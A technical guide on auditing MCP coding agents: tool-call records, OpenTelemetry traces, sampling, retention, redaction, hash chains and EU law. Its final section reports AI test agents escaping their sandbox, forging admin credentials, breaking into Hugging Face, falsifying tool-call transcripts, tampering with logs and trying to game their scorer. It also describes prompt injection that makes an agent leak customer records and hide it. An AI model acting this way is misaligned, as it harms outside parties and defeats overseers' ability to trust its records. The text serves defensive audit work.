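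latest end = last possible acceptance + longest wait in the queue + longest permitted build

Suppose a build can wait up to 30 minutes to start and then run for up to 60. If the revocation takes effect at 10:12, the last build ends by 11:42. If the code-hosting server keeps accepting the write token until the token expires at 11:08, the last build ends by 12:38. These times hold only if the clocks agree and a build can't start further jobs. Token expiry doesn't stop a nightly task, which runs every night until someone deletes it.

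After the limit has passed, the team should compare what the run should have left behind with what actually exists. For issue 412, a script would check for one pull request, one finished build and one preview, and would report any other builds, schedules, webhooks or keys. The script needs records that link these items to the run. It also needs its own account, because deleting a preview requires permissions that the agent shouldn't keep.

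Expiry and reconciliation are enough only when a late effect is harmless or easy to undo, such as a repeated test or a preview with invented data. Nobody can reliably take back payments, messages or published customer records, so if the service offers no barrier for these, the team has to add a control that applies before the effect occurs. The team could require a person's approval before each deployment, or withhold the deployment key from builds of unreviewed pull requests. Without the key, the build that started at 10:11 could still run its tests, but it couldn't put the preview online.

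## What a record of tool calls contains

A cleanup script can find the build left over from issue 412 only if some record connects that build to the agent's run. An auditor investigating the run weeks later also needs to know who authorized it, which agent and model acted, which tools the agent called with which arguments, which scopes it had, what the tools returned, and what changed. MCP has no standard format for a record containing all of this, so each company has to choose its own fields.

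### The fields for one pull request

Some answers are the same for the whole run:

| Question | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorized the run? | User, from the verified token | `u-20817` |
| | Instruction | "Fix the bug in issue 412" |
| Which agent acted? | Client ID, from the verified token | `https://editor.example/oauth/client.json` |
| | Host version, as the client reports it | `3.1` |
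| Which model acted? | Model the host requested | `code-model-5` |
| | Model that responded | `code-model-5-0915` |
| Which run was it? | Trace ID | `7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e2b9d4f8350` |

The other fields change with each event. When the agent opens its pull request at 10:08, there are three events to record:

| Field | Refused call | Step-up | Repeated call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:08:03 | 10:08:04 to 10:08:21 | 10:08:22 |
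| Operation | `create_pull_request` | Request for a broader token | `create_pull_request` |
| Main arguments | `shop/checkout`, branch `fix-412` | Scopes `issues:read`, `files:read`, `pulls:write` | `shop/checkout`, branch `fix-412` |
| Hash of all arguments | `9b1f…` | None | `9b1f…` |
| Hash of the tool's definition | `c27a…` | None | `c27a…` |
| Token the client sent (`jti`) | `b71e04c2` | None | `e40a7d19` |
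| Scopes on that token | `issues:read`, `files:read` | None | `issues:read`, `files:read`, `pulls:write` |
| Decision | Tool server refused | `u-20817` approved | Tool server allowed |
| Reply | 403, `pulls:write` missing | Token `e40a7d19` | "Opened pull request 431" |
| Change at the code host | None | None | Pull request 431, commit `5e80…` |

If the company stored only successful calls, the auditor couldn't tell why the developer had granted write permission at 10:08. The matching argument hashes show that the pull request didn't change while the consent page was open, but the developer may not have read the request, since that page may list only the scopes.

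The hash of the tool's definition lets an auditor detect changes like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, in which a server replaced a harmless tool description after installation. If the host also keeps a copy of each definition, the auditor can look up the text the model had in its context.

The `jti` connects the tool server's log to the authorization server's record of the developer's consent. It is safer to log than the token, which a thief could use. The `id` in the JSON-RPC message is a poor substitute because the same number can appear many times in one day's log. The Model Context Protocol overview forbids a client from reusing an `id` only while the client is waiting for the reply.

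The record should also show whether each field has been verified. In *Server Context*, a guide to the Model Context Protocol's Ruby SDK, a sample tool combines a user ID from the server's context and a session ID from the client's `_meta` object in one line of text. The client can send any session ID, and a reader can't tell from that line which ID came from the server.

### How a trace connects the records

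A trace is the set of linked records for one run, and each timed record in it is a span. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for producing them. To link spans from different programs, it uses Trace Context, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The main field, `traceparent`, could look like this for the repeated call:

```text
00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e2b9d4f8350-91d6e07a5c2b8f34-01
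```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `00` | Version of the format |
| `7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e2b9d4f8350` | Trace ID, the same for the whole run |
| `91d6e07a5c2b8f34` | Parent ID, which identifies the span that sent this request |
| `01` | Flags, here a sign that the caller may have recorded its own span |

Two optional fields can accompany `traceparent`. `tracestate` holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds any key-value pairs the sender passes to later services. Baggage sent with a call to the code-hosting server reaches another company, so the host should keep personal data out of it.

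Web services normally send `traceparent` as an HTTP header. A local server has no headers, so MCP puts the field in the message body, under `_meta`, where it works for both of the servers in the example:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c07e2b9d4f8350-91d6e07a5c2b8f34-01",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
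}
```

The three trace fields in `_meta` don't need a prefix, though most other official keys there do. The Model Context Protocol proposal that set their names used the plain ones because several software development kits already did. If another kit had added a prefix, its spans would not have connected to those from the other kits. A gateway that reads only HTTP headers won't find the trace ID, which is in the body, but a related proposal would let programs forward `_meta` values to headers.

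For the repeated call, the spans form a tree as follows:

1. The host created the trace ID at 10:00, along with a span for the whole run.
2. The MCP client creates a span for this call and writes its ID into `traceparent`.
3. The tool server reads the field and creates its own span, with the same trace ID and the client's span as parent.
4. The tool server calls the code host's repository service and passes on the trace ID with the ID of its own span.
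5. Each program sends its finished spans to a storage system, which matches the parent IDs.

The result, with the earlier calls left out, looks like this:

```text
invoke_agent (host)                                    10:00:00–10:12:00
├─ chat code-model-5 (host)                            10:07:58
├─ tools/call create_pull_request (MCP client): 403    10:08:03
├─ step-up authorization (MCP client)                  10:08:04–10:08:21
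├─ tools/call create_pull_request (MCP client)         10:08:22
│  └─ tools/call create_pull_request (tool server)     10:08:22
│     └─ create pull request (repository service)      10:08:23
└─ chat code-model-5 (host), final summary             10:11:57
```

The refused call has no server span. A server that checks tokens in its web layer can refuse a request before it reaches the software that creates spans, so the refusal may appear only in the client's span and the web server's access log. The build at 10:11 is also missing because the code host started it through a webhook. It would appear only if the code host put the trace ID in the webhook and the build service stored it.

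According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, a trace can follow a call from the host to the services behind the server and appear as a single tree. This works only if all the programs send their spans to the same place, but the code host's operator will normally use its own system. A talk summary from AI Engineer gives the example of a remote server that fetches web pages. If the developer doesn't control the server, everything it does appears as one opaque span. For issue 412, the developer's tree would probably stop at the client's span. The auditor would have to ask the code host for its records under the same trace ID, and the code host might not have kept them.

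Links can also break without anyone noticing. The agent framework Strands Agents has this rule: "Telemetry must never fail the tool call itself". If it can't attach the trace fields, the call goes ahead without them. This is sensible for a read call such as `get_issue`, but a company may prefer to refuse a call that publishes or deletes something when it can't store a record.

### What OpenTelemetry captures by default

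OpenTelemetry publishes agreed names, called conventions, for the fields in a span. Its conventions for generative AI and MCP have the status "Development", so the names can still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release as of 21 August.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also says existing tracing software should not switch to newer names by default. Two programs may therefore record the same kind of call under different names, and an auditor who searches for `gen_ai.tool.name` may find only some of the calls. Storing the version of the conventions with each record helps with this.

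The conventions cover the identity of the agent and the model fairly well. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the conversation and for the agent's ID, name and version. Model calls have separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response. The provider's name is less reliable because many services offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so the tracing software may record OpenAI as the provider of another company's model.

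OpenTelemetry leaves out tool call arguments and results by default. The fields that contain the model's full messages, including its tool calls and the replies, are opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information. It also recommends leaving out tool definitions by default because they can be large, so a default trace would not show that a server had replaced a tool's description.

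The official Python SDK automatically creates a span for every message a server receives. According to the Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry* guide, these spans contain the method, the protocol version, the request's `id`, the tool's name and whether an error occurred. They are collected only if the operator installs additional software to export them. The span for 10:08:22 would show that a call to `create_pull_request` succeeded, but not the user, the scopes, the arguments or the number of the pull request. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from the span whether the pull request fixed the bug or was full of customer records.

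Other tracing software has different defaults. *opentelemetry-instrumentation-mcp 0.60.0* (George, 2026), a package for the Python kit, records prompts and completions unless the user turns this off. The monitoring company Sentry records a tool's arguments only if the developer has enabled the sending of personal data, according to its *Instrument MCP Servers*. A company can check what its own setup records by calling a tool with a made-up customer name and then searching the stored traces for that name.

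### The end of MCP's logging feature

MCP has its own logging feature, through which a server sends log messages to the client, but the July revision deprecated it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), it can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Until then the feature still works, but a server may send log messages for a request only if the client set a log level in that request.

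A local server should write its log to its error output instead, where the host can capture it. OpenTelemetry is the recommended replacement for structured records. Neither gives the user of a remote server a channel for the server's messages, because the error output and OpenTelemetry spans stay with the server's operator unless the operator shares them. The Model Context Protocol migration notes for the Python kit say that "nothing in-protocol replaces" such a channel.

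The loss matters little for an audit. The server's developer chose what to put in the messages and the client chose which ones to receive, so a missing message was never much evidence of anything. Developers who used the feature to debug someone else's server will miss it more.

### Four places to record a call

The repeated call passes through the host, perhaps a gateway, the tool server and the repository service behind it. Each can keep a record, and each record has different gaps:

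| Recording point | Can record | Can't record | What its operator, or an intruder there, could falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The instruction, the model, its context, the developer's approvals, and calls to both servers | What a server did after it received a call, or calls that a thief makes with a stolen token | The instruction, the approvals and the list of calls |
| Gateway | Each HTTP request and reply, the token's fields, and its own decision to forward or refuse | `run_query`, which the client sends over stdio, and the text that led the model to a call | The contents of requests and replies, or whether they took place |
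| Tool server | The verified user, client and scopes, the arguments, and its own call to the repository service | The developer's instruction and the calls to other servers | The arguments it received and the result it returned |
| Repository service | The commit, the files in the pull request, the time, and the account that made the change | The model, and often the run and the scopes | Its own history of the repository |

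The company in the example can usually control only the first two. To reconstruct the run, it needs at least the host's record of the instruction and the model, and the repository service's record of the change. If these agree, anyone faking the history of the pull request would have had to alter records at two companies.

The repository service can't always identify the user who requested a change. If the tool server uses one account for all its customers, the service records only that account. If the tool server forwards the client's token instead (token passthrough), the service may record the wrong source. The auditor then has to rely on the tool server's log to identify the user, even though the server's operator may also be under suspicion.

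A gateway is a useful check on the host because it runs outside the developer's machine, where the agent's shell runs. An agent with access to the host's log files might be able to change them. But the gateway only handles HTTP traffic. In the example, it could show that customer records were sent out in the pull request, but not that the agent had obtained them with `run_query`. The broker in front of the database would have to supply evidence of that call.

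### Why the agent's own account is weaker evidence

At 10:11:57 the model might write, "I fixed the bug and opened pull request 431." It writes this summary from the text in its context, which includes the comments under the issue. If an attacker plants a comment that gets the model to copy customer records into a pull request, the same comment can include an instruction not to mention them. The summary can also be wrong or incomplete without an attacker, because the model can misread a tool's reply and can't report the build at 10:11 if no tool result mentioned it.

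The repository service creates its record as part of making the change. The record contains the files themselves, and the model's summary has no effect on it. An agent that still has `pulls:write` may be able to edit the pull request's description afterwards, so the auditor should check the event history as well as the current page.

The host's log is better evidence than the summary because ordinary software writes it as the calls happen. It can still be wrong about the outcome if it records only a cancellation, because a tool may finish its action after the framework has reported the call cancelled, as in Khan's tests.

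An auditor can still use the model's summary to find discrepancies to investigate first, such as when the summary lists one pull request but the code host has two.

### Trace IDs don't authenticate anyone

A trace ID is a label that the sender chooses. MCP requires only that the value has the right format, and neither the tool server nor the storage system can use it to identify who sent the request. Every server that receives a call from the run also receives the run's trace ID.

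Suppose a thief has copied the token `e40a7d19` and the `traceparent` from 10:08:22, and uses both to open another pull request at 10:40. In the code host's system, the new pull request appears in the tree for issue 412, as if the agent had opened it. The thief can also keep the call out of the tree by omitting `traceparent`, in which case the Python kit's server attaches its span to whatever span is already active on the server.

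To find such calls, the auditor should search by token. The tool server can list every call it accepted with `e40a7d19`, and the host can list every call it sent. If both lists are complete, any call on the server's list but not the host's came from somewhere else, whatever its trace ID.

### Calls that sampling drops

Traces take up storage, so many companies keep only a sample. With head sampling, a program decides at the start of a trace whether to record it. The last part of `traceparent` carries that decision to later services, and OpenTelemetry's software follows it by default.

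This is a poor way to catch rare calls. If a company keeps a share *p* of its runs, chosen at random, and a planted comment succeeds in *k* of them, the chance that it keeps none of those *k* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of runs are kept at random and five runs contain successful attacks, the chance that none of those five is kept is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that matter most for sampling model calls, such as the operation, the provider and the model. A program that decides at 10:00 whether to keep a run can't use these fields to determine that the agent will write something at 10:08.

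A thief can also abuse the flag by ending `traceparent` with `00`, which signals that the caller isn't recording. A server that follows this signal records no span for the call.

Tail sampling waits until a trace's spans have arrived before deciding whether to keep it. The company can then keep every trace that contains a write, a refusal or a step-up. The storage system has to hold all the spans until the run ends, because if it decided after 30 seconds, it would discard the run for issue 412 long before the pull request. A rule that keeps only errors would miss the theft of customer records through a permitted call, which the server records as a success.

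Keeping audit records separate from traces is safer. The host and the tool server would store the fields listed earlier for every call that changes something, every refusal and every new permission, and the company could sample the remaining spans as it likes. Twelve minutes of work on issue 412 would add only a few audit records.

### SMCP's call-chain identifier

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose an extension of MCP that would make the link between records harder to forge. SMCP stands for Secure Model Context Protocol. For the pull request, it would work like this:

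1. The developer, the agent and the tool server each register beforehand with a central registry and receive an identity code and a digital credential.
2. The agent and the tool server authenticate each other. They then create a security context and bind it to their session with the cryptographic keys from this step.
3. The call to `create_pull_request` includes a `callChainId`, which is unique to the developer's task, and a `delegatorChain`, which lists the developer and then the agent acting for them.
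4. A policy engine permits the call, denies it, or permits it with conditions, such as masking personal data in the result.
5. The tool server signs its reply and adds an `auditRef`, which points to the matching entry in its own log.

The log entry contains most of what an auditor wants to know, including the user, the agent, the tool, the policy decision and a summary of the result. OpenTelemetry's default spans don't include the user or the policy decision. The signature makes it hard for the tool server's operator to deny that the server sent the reply.

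A valid signature doesn't prove that the reply is true, because a dishonest operator can sign a false result. In the paper's example, the log holds only a summary of the result, so an auditor looking for customer records would still need the pull request itself. If a planted comment had prompted the pull request, the chain of delegation would still be genuine, because the developer did authorize the agent.

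SMCP is a design without test results. Hou and colleagues describe a workflow as its use case and list integration into existing MCP software as a near-term goal. The design also relies on sessions, which the July revision removed from MCP, so it would have to bind the security context to each request or to the access token. Registration is a larger obstacle. A company can require it for its own agents and servers, but an editor that connects to servers from thousands of independent developers would need all of them to join one registry, or several that trust one another.

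## How long traces are kept and who can rely on them

Suppose a customer complains in December that her card details appear in a pull request from 7 October, the day of the run for issue 412. To find out how they got there, an investigator needs the rows that `run_query` returned and the text that `create_pull_request` sent. But if the host stored both in full, its log duplicates part of the `payments` table. The log also holds source code from `read_file` and, if a failed login printed the connection address, the database password.

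Anyone who can read such a log, including an agent, can use the secrets in it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They had got out of their isolated test environment through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, also describes a separate test run on 19 July. Agents in that run found a signing key, and code for forging credentials with it, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read. The later agents used the key and code to become administrators of Artifactory without needing to exploit a new flaw.

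### Splitting each record by lifetime

A company can resolve much of this conflict by splitting each record into parts with different lifetimes:

| Part | In the example | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Call metadata | Time, user, token's `jti`, tool, repository, decision, number of the pull request | 183 days |
| Arguments and results, after redaction | The SQL query and the text of the pull request, without card numbers | 30 days |
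| Secrets | The access token and the database password | Never stored |

In December the investigator could still tell that the agent queried `payments` and published a pull request a few minutes later. The host's copy of the pull request's text would be gone, so the investigator would have to get it from the code host.

Disk space is a poor reason to delete anything. Take a team whose agents make 200 calls per run, at 8 KB per call, in 500 runs a day:

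200 × 8 KB × 500 × 183 days = 146,400,000 KB ≈ 146 GB

This fits on an ordinary laptop. If 1 KB of each call is metadata and the other 7 KB expire after 30 days, the total falls to about 39 GB. If results contain whole files and calls average 100 KB, the total without any expiry would be 1.8 TB, which a company with 500 runs a day can still afford. The reason to delete traces is to limit what a thief could copy.

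The main argument for keeping more is that problems may be discovered late. According to OpenAI's table of events, an agent first wrote a file of its own to Artifactory on 20 April. The alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in came 90 days later, on 19 July. By then, a 30-day limit on content would have removed everything from before 19 June, including the agents' first messages to each other in May. A team can keep the content of unusual runs longer, such as those with a refused call or a connection to a new host, but it has to choose the criteria in advance, and a harmful run may not meet any of them.

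### What European law requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has three provisions on logs, all of them for high-risk AI systems. Under *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), such a system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and oversee its operation. The other two provisions set the retention period:

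| Provision | Applies to | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Article 19 | Providers, who develop a high-risk system or put it on the market under their name | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers, who use a high-risk system in their work | Six months |

The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarizes the deployer's duty as keeping logs for at least six months, but the article itself covers only logs that the system generates automatically and that are under the deployer's control. The company in the example therefore wouldn't have to keep the code host's logs. The period must also suit the system's purpose, which can mean longer than six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override the minimum.

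Six calendar months can be as long as 184 days, such as from 1 July to 1 January, so a company with this duty should count months or add a few days to the 183. It also shouldn't assume that metadata is enough, because the events that Article 12 requires to be logged may include some of the content.

No deployer has to meet the six-month minimum yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties would have started to apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products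 that EU safety law already regulates.

An ordinary coding agent will often fall outside these rules even then, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for, and fixing a checkout bug isn't one of the listed uses. But if the company used an AI system to rate developers' performance from the traces, that system would probably count as high-risk, since the employment category includes monitoring and evaluating workers.

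The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies whenever traces contain personal data. They often do, and may include customers' details, strangers' comments on an issue and the developer's working hours. The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets a company keep data that identifies people only as long as the data's purpose requires. The regulation doesn't set a number of days, so the company must choose a period it can justify. A company with a high-risk system can point to the six-month duty, but for an ordinary coding agent it needs another reason, such as the time its security team usually takes to discover an incident.

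### What coding agents keep by default

Coding agents also store transcripts on their own, whatever the company has decided about its audit log. The defaults below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation as it stood in 2025, and either company may have changed them since:

| | On the developer's machine | On the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 30 days, adjustable | 30 days for business customers, up to five years for consumer accounts that allow training on their data |
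| Codex | Saved unless the developer turns history off | Up to 30 days for requests through OpenAI's programming interface, in logs for detecting abuse |

A company that relied on the 30-day defaults would have no transcript left by the time of the December complaint. But a developer who connects a personal account could leave the company's source code on a provider's servers for years, and the company's own deletion program couldn't delete it. The company should check the current settings for each type of account its developers use.

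### Redaction before storage

Redaction has to happen before the host writes a record to disk, because a backup may otherwise copy the original first. For each call, the host would:

1. Drop fields that always contain secrets, such as the `Authorization` header.
2. Replace every secret whose exact value it knows, such as the token it has just sent. The host doesn't know the database password if a broker holds it, so the broker has to filter its own log.
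3. Search the remaining text for patterns such as card numbers and the standard opening characters of common API keys.
4. Replace the personal data it finds with keyed hashes, described below.
5. Write the result. If any of the filters has failed, the host writes only the metadata.

Pattern searches miss data in a form they weren't written to match. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent encrypted a 16 MB archive and split it into five parts before uploading it, and others passed data around inside images. Encrypted customer records would look like random characters, so the host's filter would miss them and the host would store them. It is safer to list what to keep for each tool and drop the rest. For `run_query`, the host could store the row count and the SQL with its values replaced, but not the rows themselves. The investigator then can't recover any detail left off the list.

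Keyed hashes make up for part of that loss, since they let an investigator match values without seeing them. For a value *v* and a secret key *k*, the host stores

tag = HMAC-SHA256(*k*, *v*)

HMAC, a standard way to combine a key with a hash function, always gives the same tag for the same value and key. If the tag `7be2…` for a customer's email address appears both in a result from `run_query` and in the text of pull request 431, the investigator knows that the address went from one to the other. The host should put addresses into a uniform format before computing the tags, because a single capital letter changes the whole tag. The match also fails if the agent compressed or encoded the address.

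A hash without a key wouldn't protect the address. Someone with a list of 50,000 possible customers could hash every entry in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. With HMAC, that person also needs *k*, which a separate service should hold, computing tags on request. The service has to limit requests, or an intruder could use it to test the same list. If the company replaces the key each month and eventually destroys the old ones, nobody can compute tags to compare with the old records. Until then, the GDPR treats the tags as personal data, because the company can link them to people.

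Tags can also help investigators match secrets. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same break-in. A company that kept only tags of the credentials its filter removed could still make this match. Hugging Face would send the two credentials it had replaced, and the company would compute their tags and search for them.

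### Access, holds and deletion

The people and programs that handle the records need different rights:

| Role | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Host and gateway | Nothing | Add records |
| Developer | Records of their own runs | Dispute an entry |
| Security staff on call | Metadata | Place a hold |
| Investigator | Redacted content of named runs, once a second person has approved | Search for tags |
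| Deletion program | Dates and holds | Delete expired records |

The host can add records to the log but not read or change them, so an agent that takes over the host can't erase earlier records. The log should also record who reads it, since a manager could otherwise use it to follow a developer's working day call by call.

Developers need access to the log because it may be used against them. If it shows that `u-20817` approved write permission at 10:08, that developer should be able to check the entry and object to it. Surapani and colleagues argue that people must be able to trace an agent's action to a human, limit it to what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. In their review, few documented deployments reliably offered all three from end to end.

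A legal hold suspends deletion for records that may become evidence. Security staff select the runs by user, token or date, and the deletion program skips them. Holds on content are the most urgent because content expires first. A hold placed after the December complaint would save only the metadata, but one placed after a complaint on 1 November could also have saved the content. OpenAI had a similar early chance to place a hold. According to its own timeline, an internal team noticed agents using the improvised message board around 26 May, almost two months before the company connected its agents with the break-in. Each hold also needs an owner and a review date, because a forgotten hold keeps personal data indefinitely.

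The company has to delete expired content from the search index, the backups and any copies held by a monitoring vendor. Backups are the hardest, because removing single records from an archive is slow. The company can instead encrypt each day's content with a separate key and destroy that key on day 30, which makes every copy of that day's content unreadable at once. Before destroying the key, it has to re-encrypt any records under a hold with a different one. A second program should then check the deletion by restoring a backup and trying to read a sample of expired records. An empty search result isn't sufficient evidence, because the index entry may be gone while the data is still on disk.

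### Detecting a changed record

Access rights don't stop an administrator who can change them. A hash chain at least makes such changes detectable. For record number *i*, with the text *r*ᵢ, the log computes

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

The sign ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces before hashing them, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each record is stored with the previous record's hash. Here are three records from the run, with invented and shortened hashes:

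| Record | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_issue` read issue 412 | `0000…` | `3d7a…` |
| 2 | `run_query` read `payments` | `3d7a…` | `b80f…` |
| 3 | `create_pull_request` opened pull request 431 | `b80f…` | `61ce…` |

The host sends the latest hash, `61ce…`, somewhere the log's administrator can't change it, such as an account belonging to the company's auditor.

Suppose the administrator changes `payments` to `orders` in record 2 to hide the query. An auditor recomputes the hash of record 2 and gets `e90b…`. Record 3 still contains `b80f…` as the previous hash, so the auditor knows someone has changed record 2 or its hash.

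A more careful administrator recomputes everything that follows:

| Record | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_issue` read issue 412 | `0000…` | `3d7a…` |
| 2 | `run_query` read `orders` | `3d7a…` | `e90b…` |
| 3 | `create_pull_request` opened pull request 431 | `e90b…` | `27d4…` |

This chain is consistent, but it ends in `27d4…`, while the auditor's copy is `61ce…`, so the auditor can tell that the log has changed but not where. If the host had also sent the hash after each earlier record, the auditor could trace the change to record 2.

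If the host sends a copy of the hash only when the run ends at 10:12, an intruder has until then to rewrite the trace of the whole run. Sending a hash after every record that involves a write removes most of this opportunity and adds little overhead.

The chain also has to remain verifiable after routine deletion. The text *r*ᵢ should contain the metadata and a keyed hash of the content, but not the content. The deletion program can then remove the content on day 30 without changing any *h*ᵢ. When the oldest metadata expires, the program keeps the last deleted record's hash as the chain's new starting point.

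A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start or a call that the host never recorded. For example, if an agent uses a stolen password to log in to the database from its shell, the hashes of the three records above still match. To find either problem, the auditor has to compare the host's log with one from another system, such as the broker's list of queries.

### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face records

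Three groups reconstructed the July break-in from different records. The agents weren't using MCP, but the investigators had to answer the same questions about which agent did what, and why.

Hugging Face worked mainly from logs recovered from a code sandbox the agents had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI could trace events further back. It had preserved Artifactory's storage on 5 July, when it took Artifactory offline after an earlier compromise, and it also had the models' reasoning. OpenAI's table of events runs from April to July and gives most times to the minute.

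Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

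The groups disagree about why the agents broke in. The agents' task was to exploit flaws in software, and an automatic scorer would judge their answers. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI describes the break-in similarly. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Many were already convinced that their task had no solution. A log of actions can't settle this, because an agent would download the same files for either purpose. The transcripts are better evidence, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that influenced its actions.

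Even these unusually complete records had gaps:

| Problem | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|
| Container resets erased recent activity from many transcripts | The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Transcripts had no times for individual actions | The researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones |
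| OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it | The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out |
| Agents falsified some tool calls | At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a call that differs from what the agent really ran |

The falsified calls are the most serious problem for an auditor. Agents had taken over part of the system that executed their tool calls, so a transcript could show one command while another ran. A hash chain would have preserved the false entry. Every case the researchers found was a small, obvious test, but they note that subtler cases would be harder to detect.

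OpenAI's report acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their logs, but says none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That fits the researchers' finding only if those logs are different from the transcripts the researchers received. The researchers' account of the transcripts is more convincing because they counted the cases and describe one in detail, in which a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

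The researchers also couldn't read everything themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). They delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The researchers saw no sign that the agents had lied to them, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

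Some of the evidence was available two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
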